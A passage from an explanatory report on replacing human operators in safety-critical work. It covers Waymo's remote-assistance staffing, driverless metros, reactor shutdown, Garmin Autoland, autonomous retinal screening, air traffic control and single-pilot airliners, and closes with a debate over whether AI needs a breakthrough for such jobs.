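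Waymo's human helpers could spend an average of less than 1.8 minutes on each ride, even if they were never idle. With seventy on duty at all times, they provided 11,760 hours of work a week, while the fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

### The staffing arithmetic

One helper can serve many cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same moment. If a helper serves N cars, each car sends L requests an hour, and each request takes s hours to handle, then

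share of the helper's time that is busy = N × L × s

When the result is above 1, requests arrive faster than the helper can answer them and the queue grows. Even when it is somewhat below 1, cars may wait a long time, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches. The companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often people intervene, so the values of L and s in the table are invented. N is 43, the number of cars per helper at Waymo.

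| Conditions | Requests per car per hour (L) | Time per request (s) | Share of the helper's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.5 | 1 minute | 36% |
| Busy evening | 1 | 1.5 minutes | 108% |
| Citywide power cut | 10 | 2 minutes | 1,433% |

Waymo's own ratio of 70 helpers to 3,000 cars means the system can keep up only if the average car needs less than 84 seconds of help an hour. Cars that are parked or charging need none, so those on the road can have somewhat more.

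On most days, cars run into trouble mostly independently of one another. A blocked alley in Phoenix and a confusing detour in Los Angeles produce requests at different times, so a shared pool of helpers can handle both. But a power cut raises L for every car in the city at once. It may also raise s, because a junction full of stationary cars takes longer to understand.

Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. With the invented values for a power cut, those cars would have needed 267 helpers, nearly four times the 70 Waymo reported worldwide two months later. If every car had sent one request at the same moment, and each request took a minute to answer, 70 helpers would have needed over 11 minutes to reach the last car. By then the waiting cars might have blocked others and caused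 more requests.

Hiring more people would be expensive. To answer 800 simultaneous one-minute requests within two minutes, Waymo would need 400 helpers, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. It would be better for the cars to request help less often, or to wait somewhere out of the way. Fewer requests would also be risky, because some of those confirmations presumably prevent mistakes.

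### Critics and replies

Cummings told Reuters after the power cut that remote staff exist for the times when the system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and to require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators would be "derelict" if, after a failed response to a blackout, they did not demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

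An earthquake might put out traffic lights, block roads and damage the phone network that carries the cars' requests for remote help, all at the same time. Waymo's driving record contains no such event, so even 271 million miles provide almost no evidence of how its cars would cope.

Waymo's general reply is that its crash rates could not be so much lower than human drivers' if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that drivers meet. This is a good argument about hazards common enough to affect the crash rate, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but it does not answer complaints about blocked ambulances. After the power cut, Waymo said it would adjust its technology to such events, though the cars stranded on 4 July suggest that mass stoppages remain a problem.

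California has addressed part of the criticism. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must now respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The rules should help at a single fire or crime scene but will help less when the cars are stuck. They also do not provide the proof Koopman asked for.

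### How the 2021 assessment has fared

In 2021, Cummings thought that driverless cars had not reached the stage of a working demonstration in a realistic environment. They are now well past that stage. On the streets of several large cities, they do what she thought would require a breakthrough in reasoning, and they crash less than people do. They also meet the standard she later set for cars, of being slightly better than the average human driver, at least for injuries on the streets that Waymo and IIHS studied.

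Part of her assessment has held up well. She doubted that the cars could work reliably in bad weather, and Waymo still has trouble with floods. Its published comparison covers five areas that get little snow, so it provides no evidence about driving in snow. She also expected machine learning to fail in situations that required understanding context, and the construction zones look like an example. She was probably wrong to assume that such failures would be frequent and harmful enough to keep a driver in the car. Most of them end with a stationary car or a near miss, and on city streets the lives saved by the cars' steady attention seem to outweigh them.

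Her more recent remark that remote staff are "babysitting" the cars is only partly fair, because Waymo's staff wait for requests for help rather than watching the cars constantly. But she is right that the service cannot run without them, as became clear in San Francisco when they fell behind on requests.

Waymo's system replaces the human driver in avoiding crashes on mapped city streets. No person is ready to correct it in time, and its crash record is better than that of human drivers. It still needs people's help to complete every trip without getting in anybody's way, so for that task it multiplies what each worker can do, with about one helper for 43 cars. People Waymo does not employ also help. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to get it to call support, according to GSMinfo, and San Francisco's firefighters lost time moving a stuck Waymo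 on their way to the burning substation.

Since November 2026, Waymo has continued to test its system on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Testing for the driverless service that California has banned takes place outside the state. Each of these test cars again needs its own driver, so on freeways the system neither replaces human drivers nor does much to let one person handle more cars.

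## Automation without an operator in aviation, rail, nuclear plants and medicine

Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s with software far simpler than a robotaxi's. They have the track to themselves, while Waymo's cars share the street with cyclists, school buses and roadworks. Other machines without any apparent capacity for abstraction shut down nuclear reactors, land small aircraft in an emergency and screen people with diabetes for eye disease. Yet decades of automation have not replaced air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and the nature of their jobs explains this as much as the machines' limits do.

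### Driverless metros

A control computer tracks every train on the line and works out how far each one may go, usually to a point safely behind the train ahead. A computer on the train then keeps checking that it could still stop before that point. The braking distance is

d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the rate of braking. A train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour (22 metres a second) and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres, plus whatever distance it covers before the brakes take hold. If the train is going too fast for the remaining distance, or loses contact with the control system, it brakes.

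None of this would protect someone who had fallen onto the track. Many driverless lines therefore have a wall along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train is at the platform. The train cannot leave until the doors have closed. Tunnels and fences keep people off the rest of the line, so the software rarely has to tell a child from a plastic bag on the track ahead.

A driverless train can nearly always stop when something goes wrong. Passengers can't stay in a tunnel indefinitely, so control room staff talk to them and send somebody to move the train if necessary. But stopping is the wrong response to some emergencies. A train on fire should normally continue to the next station, where people can get out, and the operating company has to plan for that in advance.

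Most main-line trains still have drivers, although driving them is not obviously harder than driving a metro train. Their tracks have level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers, and fencing thousands of miles of railway would cost a great deal. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron-ore trains on its own railway through a sparsely populated part of Western Australia.

### Automatic reactor shutdown

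A reactor protection system measures a few quantities, such as the reactor's power, temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if one of them passes a set limit. Several separate channels measure each quantity, and typically two must agree before the system acts, so one faulty sensor cannot cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the system cuts the current. The rods then drop into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A power cut has the same effect.

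The system drops the control rods when the pressure is too high, whatever the cause. Its designers could not list every fault that might overheat a reactor, but most such faults eventually push one of the measured quantities past its limit. A simple rule can therefore deal with many events that nobody foresaw, as long as dropping the rods is the right response to all of them.

After the control rods stop the chain reaction, the fuel still produces heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically, as designed, when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted while workers tried to pump in water with fire engines. The plant's designers had not prepared the operators for this situation.

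Operators can also make an emergency worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, pumps automatically began sending emergency water into the reactor, but the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow. A nuclear plant's protection system handles the first seconds of an emergency, when an operator would be too slow, but operators still handle the hours that follow.

### Emergency landings in small aircraft

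Garmin, an American maker of aviation electronics, designed its Autoland system for aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can switch itself on when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses a runway within reach based on the runway's length, the weather and the remaining fuel, then flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. It also broadcasts its route and landing plans to air traffic controllers, according to NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport*. Controllers have to move other aircraft out of the way because the system cannot follow their instructions.

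Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft near Denver without injuring anyone, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The aircraft dated from 1984, and its owners had fitted Autoland in February 2025, King Air Magazine reports. The only people on board were two pilots, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). Both were conscious, and they chose to leave the system on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex.

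So the landing did not test how Autoland performs when nobody can take over. One success in one attempt shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system fails less than 95 percent of the time. But Autoland can be less reliable than a pilot and still be worth having. If the only pilot is unconscious, the passengers will probably die without it, so even a system that failed one landing in ten would save most of them. An airline that made hundreds of landings a day with such a system would have dozens of crashes every day.

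### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program called IDx-DR to screen for it. No clinician has to interpret the images or the result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) described IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

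Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery take two photographs of each eye. A first program checks within seconds whether the pictures show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If the pictures fail this check, the staff retake them, and if the new ones also fail, the software recommends drops to widen the patient's pupils. In the trial, nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops.

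A second program looks for disease only after this step. It has separate detectors for the typical signs, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their findings into a single result. For usable pictures, the two possible results are to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

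The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary-care sites, where staff had four hours of training. Expert photographers also took more detailed images of each patient's eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded these images to determine who had more than mild disease. The table covers the 852 patients with a completed grading.

| Specialists' grading | Program said "refer" | Program said "rescreen in 12 months" | Pictures not good enough |
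|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (208) | 173 | 25 | 10 |
| Mild disease or none (644) | 65 | 556 | 23 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Among the 819 patients with usable pictures, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. (These figures include statistical adjustments, so they differ slightly from the raw counts.)

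The program gave no diagnosis for the 33 patients whose pictures were not good enough, and ten of them had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88 percent) get a referral, compared with 173 (83 percent) if it sends the 33 home.

An engineer would reject a reactor protection system that missed one demand in eight. A screening program with that error rate can still be useful because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should be tested again a year later. The program also detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form. The alternative is often no examination, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly detected between 33 and 73 percent of cases by the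 same standard. Some of the researchers had ties to the program's maker, which had an interest in this comparison.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the surgeries' less experienced photographers and partly to a stricter standard of comparison. They also found that eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and that six of them had received a result from the program advising them to come back in a year. Better photographs would not prevent this, because the program checks only for diabetic eye disease. A patient could easily take a negative result to mean that her eyes are healthy.

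### Restricting the domain and failing safely

Engineers did much of the work on all these systems outside the software. They limited what the machine had to do, changed its surroundings so that it would encounter fewer unexpected situations, and provided a safe fallback for when it could not continue.

| System | Operating domain | What people do to the surroundings | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
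| Driverless metro | One railway | Keep people and vehicles off the track | Stop, or continue to the next station |
| Reactor shutdown | A few measured limits and one response | Separate the sensors and their power supplies | Rods drop if the power fails |
| Autoland | Emergency landings on suitable runways | Clear other aircraft out of the way | A pilot, if one is able to fly |
| Retinal screening | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Use one kind of camera, trained staff and eye drops | Retake the picture or refer the patient |

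Autoland fits this pattern least well. It has to land in whatever weather there is when the pilot collapses, and it may have no fallback of its own, because it is the fallback for the pilot. Regulators can accept this only because people use autoland when the alternative is a plane that no one can fly.

Restricting a machine to a limited domain works best when the machine can measure whether it is still inside that domain. A metro train's computer can measure speed and position, and the retinal system can measure focus. The FDA's authorisation letter limits the retinal system to adults with diabetes, which a receptionist can check from the patient's records. A self-driving car has no short list of readings that separates ordinary traffic from situations it cannot interpret correctly. The retinal system's quality check also has this weakness, because it accepts a sharp photograph of an eye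 with an unusual disease.

A fallback should also not depend on whatever has failed. When the magnets holding up the control rods lose power, the rods fall and shut down the reactor. Engineers often design train brakes to need air pressure or electricity to stay off, so the brakes come on if that supply is lost. By contrast, a robotaxi that has to ask a remote helper before it moves out of the way depends on the phone network and on someone being free to answer.

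### Why air traffic control resists automation

Freethink's article on air traffic control, by an engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing, argues that technology can carry out only the functions its designers planned for, and that it can follow standard procedures but not change them. Procedures keep air traffic safe in ordinary conditions, but safety depends on controllers' judgement when something unplanned happens, so she concludes that people will remain central to air traffic control for a long time.

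Her example is a small aircraft whose instruments cannot confirm that its landing gear is down. The controller arranges for the pilot to fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels and says they appear to be down. The controller also has fire engines stand by in case the gear collapses. The aircraft circles back and lands safely.

This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. She writes that such scenarios occur regularly, so designers could plan for this one with a camera beside the runway and a rule to call the fire engines. The closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001 is a better example. Controllers had to land thousands of aircraft quickly, many at airports other than their destinations, and no procedure covered anything on that scale.

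The premise that machines can do only what their designers planned is also weaker than when she wrote, because GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of games that nobody had explained to it. But no one has shown that such a model can do this with real aircraft, and the language models researchers tested on controllers' radio exchanges did poorly.

A machine already takes precedence over the air traffic controller when two aircraft get dangerously close. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that instructs the pilots to climb or descend. In 2002, near Überlingen in Germany, a controller told one crew to descend while this system was instructing them to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft that was descending on its own system's instruction. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Pilots must now follow the system if it contradicts the controller.

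The collision-avoidance system needs only the other aircraft's position and movement to select one of a few manoeuvres. It can't work out which of two airports should take an aircraft that is short of fuel. A control centre also can't stop work when there is a situation its computers can't handle. It can keep aircraft on the ground, but somebody has to keep those already in the air apart until they land.

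Automation still lets an air traffic controller do more. Existing tools warn of possible conflicts and suggest the order in which aircraft should land. When a block of airspace gets too busy for one controller, a second can help or take over part of it. If better tools let one controller handle more aircraft before needing help, fewer controllers could manage the same traffic, but each block would still need someone in charge.

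### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. A longer-term plan would put only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas and concluded that, with current cockpits, cruising with one pilot at the controls could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two.

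Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in airliner simulators for their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Some of the results were favourable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after one pilot had been resting as they did in normal operation, and pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable, though they were bored. There were few participants.

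Several problems remained:

- A pilot who falls ill needs somebody to notice. In a simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average, and existing sensors are less accurate than a colleague. A system that watches for odd control inputs doesn't help much in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.
- A pilot who has just woken up may be groggy for up to 35 minutes, but an emergency may not wait that long.
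- A pilot flying alone has nobody to check her decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot had returned.
- Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, while the rest periods in the experiments lasted two and a half.

Of the problems with single-pilot airliners, only the lack of a second opinion has much to do with abstraction. The others arise because the flight still depends on a person, who can fall ill, sleep or need the toilet, and who no longer has a backup. A fully automatic airliner would avoid these other problems, but its software would have to make every decision that the pilots now make.

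European rules already let one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the proposal extends an existing practice. Some of the new cockpit systems might solve part of the problem, but the makers had not given the researchers details of them. The finding is therefore that nobody has yet shown reduced crews to be equally safe, not that they are more dangerous.

### The value of a second pilot

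A companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), describes cases in which American pilots became incapacitated in the 1980s. In the 32 cases on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

The study puts medical incapacitation in flight at 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, or 45 per billion. Suppose an airliner with one pilot would crash in every such case unless an automatic system saved it. Aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one per billion flight hours, so to keep these crashes within it, the system would have to succeed in at least 44 of every 45 cases, or about 98 percent. It would also have to take over almost at once during take-off and landing, when the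 aircraft is close to the ground.

Pilots often become impaired without losing consciousness. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The figure is uncertain because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably included tiredness. Still, it is tens of thousands of times higher than the rate of medical incapacitation. A system that detects only unconscious pilots would miss most of these cases.

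Many small aircraft, including some business jets, are allowed to fly with one pilot. Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators accept this partly because fewer people would die in a crash. But even in small jets, the trend is not always towards fewer pilots. On 29 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew an exemption that had let a single pilot fly certain older Cessna Citations (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The exemption had lasted 40 years, and its withdrawal affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

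### What medicine allows software to decide

Retinal screening remains the clearest case of a learned system that gives a medical result without a doctor. The FDA cleared a second such system, EyeArt, in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a newer one on more than 1,200 patients. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, "autonomous" means that the program decides whom to refer, but doesn't make the final diagnosis. A specialist examines the patients it refers and decides on treatment. The maker accepts legal liability for the result, which is unusual.

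Mammography still depends more on doctors than diabetic eye screening does. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. This may be partly because radiologists already read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, so software working alone would have to match them, while many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination.

Doctors also let machines act alone when no doctor could arrive in time. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds. Like a reactor protection system, it monitors one main quantity and has very few possible responses.

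Anaesthesia has been harder to automate. In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a machine that sedated healthy adults during routine examinations of the stomach or bowel and reduced or stopped the drug if their breathing weakened. Even for this narrow use, an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. Stopping the drug keeps a patient safe only if she then breathes, and someone has to help if she doesn't. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 after poor sales.

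### Regulators' positions on learned systems

EASA sorts AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide and act while a person oversees them, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

EASA's formal rules do not yet cover Level 3. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a proposal from November 2025 covers only systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will follow. In June 2026 EASA published draft technical guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the person is remote or absent, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft shows that EASA is willing to consider such systems, but it does not approve any.

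EASA wants to try new airliner cockpit technology with two pilots on board first. It says a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness might eventually justify new ways of flying, if data from normal two-pilot flights show a safety benefit. Those data would show engineers how the technology behaves while someone can still correct it, but they would be weaker evidence of how it performs alone, because a second pilot may fix problems that then never appear in the data.

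AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to speed up the integration of automated flight-deck technology. The agreement concerns how regulators approve equipment and does not cover removing pilots.

Medical regulators face a different problem because a learned program may change after approval. The makers of IDx-DR locked their program before the trial, so the FDA assessed the same version they had tested. Under guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, a company can now submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This suits updates that make a program better at detecting the same disease in the same kind of patient. Extending the program to detect another disease, such as glaucoma,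 would normally require a new authorisation.

### When the operator can leave

Automation can replace an operator most easily when one organisation controls the surroundings. A metro company can build a wall along its platforms, but an air traffic control centre has to deal with airlines, private pilots and weather that it doesn't control. This difference would remain even if both used the same software.

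How safe a machine must be also depends on what would happen without it. Autoland has to be better than an unconscious pilot, while a single-pilot airliner has to meet the exceptionally high standard of two alert pilots. The standard rises further with the number of people at risk. A modest program can therefore be useful in a surgery that had no eye specialist available, even if it could not replace anyone in a cockpit.

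The time available to act can matter as much as accuracy. The retinal system can pass a difficult case to someone elsewhere, while a reactor protection system or a defibrillator has to act before a person could. Pilots and controllers often have enough time to think of something the designers did not, but not enough to send for an expert.

In many of these cases people still do part of the work, at another time or place. Metro staff sit in a control room, and eye specialists see only the patients who need them. When a job can be divided this way, the on-site operator can be removed long before a machine can do the whole job. When it cannot, changing the surroundings may still be quicker than improving the machine. For example, a railway that wants driverless trains on a line with a level crossing could replace the crossing with a bridge instead of waiting for software that recognises every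 kind of obstruction.

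## Whether a breakthrough is needed

A taxi company cannot change the surroundings to suit its vehicles the way a railway company can, so driverless taxis have to handle more situations by themselves. Many researchers think this will require an ability that current AI lacks, though they disagree about which one. Others expect present methods to be enough, and some argue that safety-critical work should use simpler systems instead.

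### What counts as a breakthrough

The claim that safety-critical work needs a breakthrough is hard to test without a definition, because companies and journalists use the word for many advances in AI. In this section, a breakthrough means a method that could not be reached by adding more data, computing power and engineering to current approaches. A faster chip or a better map does not qualify, even if it helps a great deal.

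As developers train larger systems, error rates often fall along a curve something like this:

error rate = f + a / C^b

C is the computing power, a and b describe how the error rate falls as C grows, and f is the error rate that remains however much computing power is used. If f is higher than the error rate a job allows, the job needs a different method. If f is lower, present methods could in principle do the job, and the open question is how much computing power they would need.

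Suppose the floor is zero and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the errors (an invented figure). Cutting errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would then take over four million times as much computing power. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times more computing power by 2030, and that developers will use it two to six times more efficiently each year. If efficiency tripled every year for four years, the combined effect would be about a 10,000-fold increase, and errors would fall to 1 in 1,600. Engineers would have to cut errors about another sixfold by other means, perhaps by narrowing the operating domain.

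The meaning of "current" also depends on the date. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so they might be part of the breakthrough Cummings was waiting for when she wrote in 2021. By late 2026 they were ordinary practice, and the useful question is what is still missing.

The need for a breakthrough may differ from job to job. Waymo's cars already avoid crashes on mapped city streets better than human drivers do, so that job needs no further breakthrough. On freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes, it is still unclear whether one is needed.

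### Context and causes

Cummings thinks AI still needs a way of computing with context and causes. Suppose a program has learned from recordings that traffic keeps out of lanes with cones in them. That rule fails if the wind blows the cones into a ditch. A driver who knows that workers put out cones because a lane is closed will realise that the lane is probably still closed. She can predict what happens when one thing changes and the rest stays the same, which a correlation alone does not reveal.

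Cummings does not say how to build such a system. A panel report by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, suggests that a body could help. The panel argues that systems that only read text or watch video typically learn correlations, while a robot can push something, see what happens and revise its idea of the cause. The panel considers a body sufficient for learning causes in this way, but not strictly necessary. GPT-6 Astra, which has no body, tested its ideas about ARC Prize's games by acting in them.

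Cummings also doubts that combining two older kinds of AI, symbolic and connectionist, would be enough. Symbolic AI represents human knowledge as facts and rules; her example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Connectionist AI, which includes deep learning, learns from examples. In her hierarchy of skill, rule, knowledge and expertise, connectionist AI approximates the bottom-up work and symbolic AI supplies the stored rules. Combining them would still leave out the top two levels, knowledge and expertise, and she thinks neither kind of AI can handle much uncertainty.

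This assumes that a combination can do only what its parts can do separately. Even Deep Blue is an awkward example, because it chose most of its moves by searching ahead with a model of the game, which is closer to planning, her third rung, than to following a stored procedure. But chess has no hidden information, so Deep Blue never had to identify a piece it could only partly see.

### Neural networks joined to rules

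The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for the hybrids that Cummings doubts. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he described a simple neural network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would see that the rule is to return whatever comes in. A programmer can write that rule into a symbolic program with a variable, "output x for any x", so it works even for numbers nobody has tried.

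In a car that combines a neural network with written rules, the network might report a school bus ahead with its red lights flashing. A rule would then keep the car stationary until the lights go off, whatever the bus looks like. The AAAI panel explains that this approach is attractive because formal reasoning guarantees a correct conclusion if the premises are true, whereas language models produce reasoning that is merely plausible. Amazon already sells a service that checks a language model's answers against a set of rules.

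A guarantee that a car will follow a rule does not ensure that the car will recognise when the rule applies. A rule might have helped with Waymo's school-bus violations, because the cars generally recognised that they had to stop but then moved off too soon. A rule about construction zones would not help a car that failed to recognise one, because the car would never apply the rule.

Recent systems also make it harder to distinguish hybrids from scaling. Astra wrote programs to find routes through a maze and to check its own predictions, so a neural network produced the symbols it needed. Marcus could reasonably count this in favour of hybrids. Someone who favours scaling could reply that the network learned to write the programs without engineers designing a symbolic reasoner for it.

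### Program search guided by intuition

Chollet defines intelligence as adapting to "unknown unknowns", and says that automation at best handles known unknowns in known tasks. To address this, he proposes program search, in which a system tries combinations of small operations from a library until it finds a program that reproduces the given examples. Because the result is a program, it can apply exactly the same steps to a new case.

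The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 100 operations, there are 100^10 possible programs of ten steps, and a computer testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Chollet wants a neural network to provide intuition about which operations look promising. If it narrowed the choice to three at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain, and the computer could test them in less than a tenth of a second. But the search would fail if, at any step, the right operation was not among the three.

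Program search suits ARC puzzles because their demonstrations show whether a candidate program works, but a car facing an odd arrangement of cones has no such demonstrations. It could search for an explanation of what its sensors detect, but several explanations may fit, and it may have to choose between them before it has seen enough. Program search therefore helps more directly with recombining abstractions than with handling uncertainty, which worried Cummings most.

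### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed building systems around a world model, a learned simulator of what will happen next. In a 2022 paper, he described a machine that turns what it perceives into a compact description of the situation. It then predicts where several possible sequences of actions would lead and picks the one with the lowest penalty, where injuring someone would carry a large penalty.

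LeCun's model is meant to predict only what matters and can be predicted, such as whether the car ahead will brake. It does not predict every pixel of a future video, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a driver does not need to. A car with a good world model might avoid a closed lane because it predicts that workers will be in its path, even if it has never encountered that arrangement of signs.

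A world model can also be wrong, and errors are most likely in situations unlike those it learned from. The Cruise car that braked in front of an oncoming Prius had wrongly predicted that the Prius would turn. To be safe, a planner needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, and should favour actions that are acceptable even if those predictions are wrong.

Bengio and colleagues report that leading robot models can follow a command such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but still do badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. These models face the problem that LeCun wants world models to solve, though they are not his systems.

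### Learning on the job

A classic trained model's weights stay fixed, so it will not remember a mistake the next day, whereas a taxi driver who misreads a closed ramp and nearly hits a digger probably will. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel listed the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past episodes among the basic shortcomings of current systems.

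Learning on the job would reduce how often a system meets the same situation unprepared, but it cannot help on the first encounter, which may be fatal. It also makes the system harder to approve, since the version in use is no longer the one engineers tested. For example, after testing, a car might wrongly learn from a hundred empty junctions that it can safely roll through a stop sign.

A company can avoid much of this by collecting its cars' experiences, retraining the software centrally and testing the new version before releasing it. This requires engineering, not a breakthrough, and Waymo already does a version of it through repeated software updates. The process is slower than a driver learning from experience. Continuous learning would be a breakthrough if it let a system learn safely from one event without this delay.

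### The case for present methods

AI developers are spending heavily because they expect more computing power to keep improving their systems. OpenAI has announced plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure, and Meta $65 billion. Part of their evidence comes from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its computing power and its performance. Bengio and colleagues report that these laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but caution that they are observed patterns and may break down.

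The second part of the case is reasoning at run time, which Bengio and colleagues credit with particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, also describes new approaches overcoming apparent limits to scaling, but still calls reliability a key challenge.

Abilities that look absent can also appear suddenly. Language models were poor at adding large numbers but improved sharply when people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers who had concluded that the models lacked some component necessary for arithmetic would have been wrong. Some abilities on the critics' lists may also turn out to be within reach of current models, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

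The third part is simulation. An event that a car meets once in ten million miles may not appear in its training data, but engineers can take an ordinary recording, add a child or a skidding lorry, and run the scene thousands of times with small changes. In 2021, Waymo published simulations of its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product. Most of the crashes were also of familiar kinds, so the results show more about steady driving than about novel situations.

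Simulation helps most where someone can check the answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that where checking is hard, training on generated data can make errors build up over successive generations of models. A simulator can detect whether two cars collided, but it is much harder to generate a crowd around an accident, with a police officer waving cars through a red light, and be sure that the people behave as real people would.

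There is some evidence that general-purpose systems have also become more reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that reliability had improved since January 2025 and that fabricated answers had become less common. But irrelevant information can still lower accuracy on mathematics problems, and a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task. Bengio and colleagues concluded that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical fields require.

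Chollet credits much of the success of driverless cars to millions of lines of human-written code, and rejects the optimists' explanation that companies got there by adding data and enlarging a model. His account is evidence against relying on scaling alone. But ordinary engineering is not a breakthrough under the definition above, so it also supports part of the optimists' conclusion by suggesting that AI can do some safety-critical jobs without one.

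### Simpler systems instead

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, rejects the assumption that the way to make AI safe is to make it more capable or more reliable. The paper responds to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and draws on system safety, the engineering study of how accidents arise from interactions between machines, people and organisations.

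He treats reliability as a property of a component and safety as a property of the whole system, so a system can have one without the other. When a government uses an accurate facial recognition program to persecute a minority, the component is reliable but the system is unsafe. Weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but the system is still safe because pilots receive newer measurements during the flight and are trained to respond to sudden changes.

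Dobbe's case against general-purpose AI in critical work rests on what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. A bridge builder is limited by the strength of steel, but software has no such physical limit, so companies keep adding functions and patching the problems that result. The limit becomes people's ability to understand what they have built. In Leveson's view, the worst problems arise when no one knows what a program is supposed to do or which actions it must avoid. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because their makers intend them for almost any use and nobody can fully inspect how they work.

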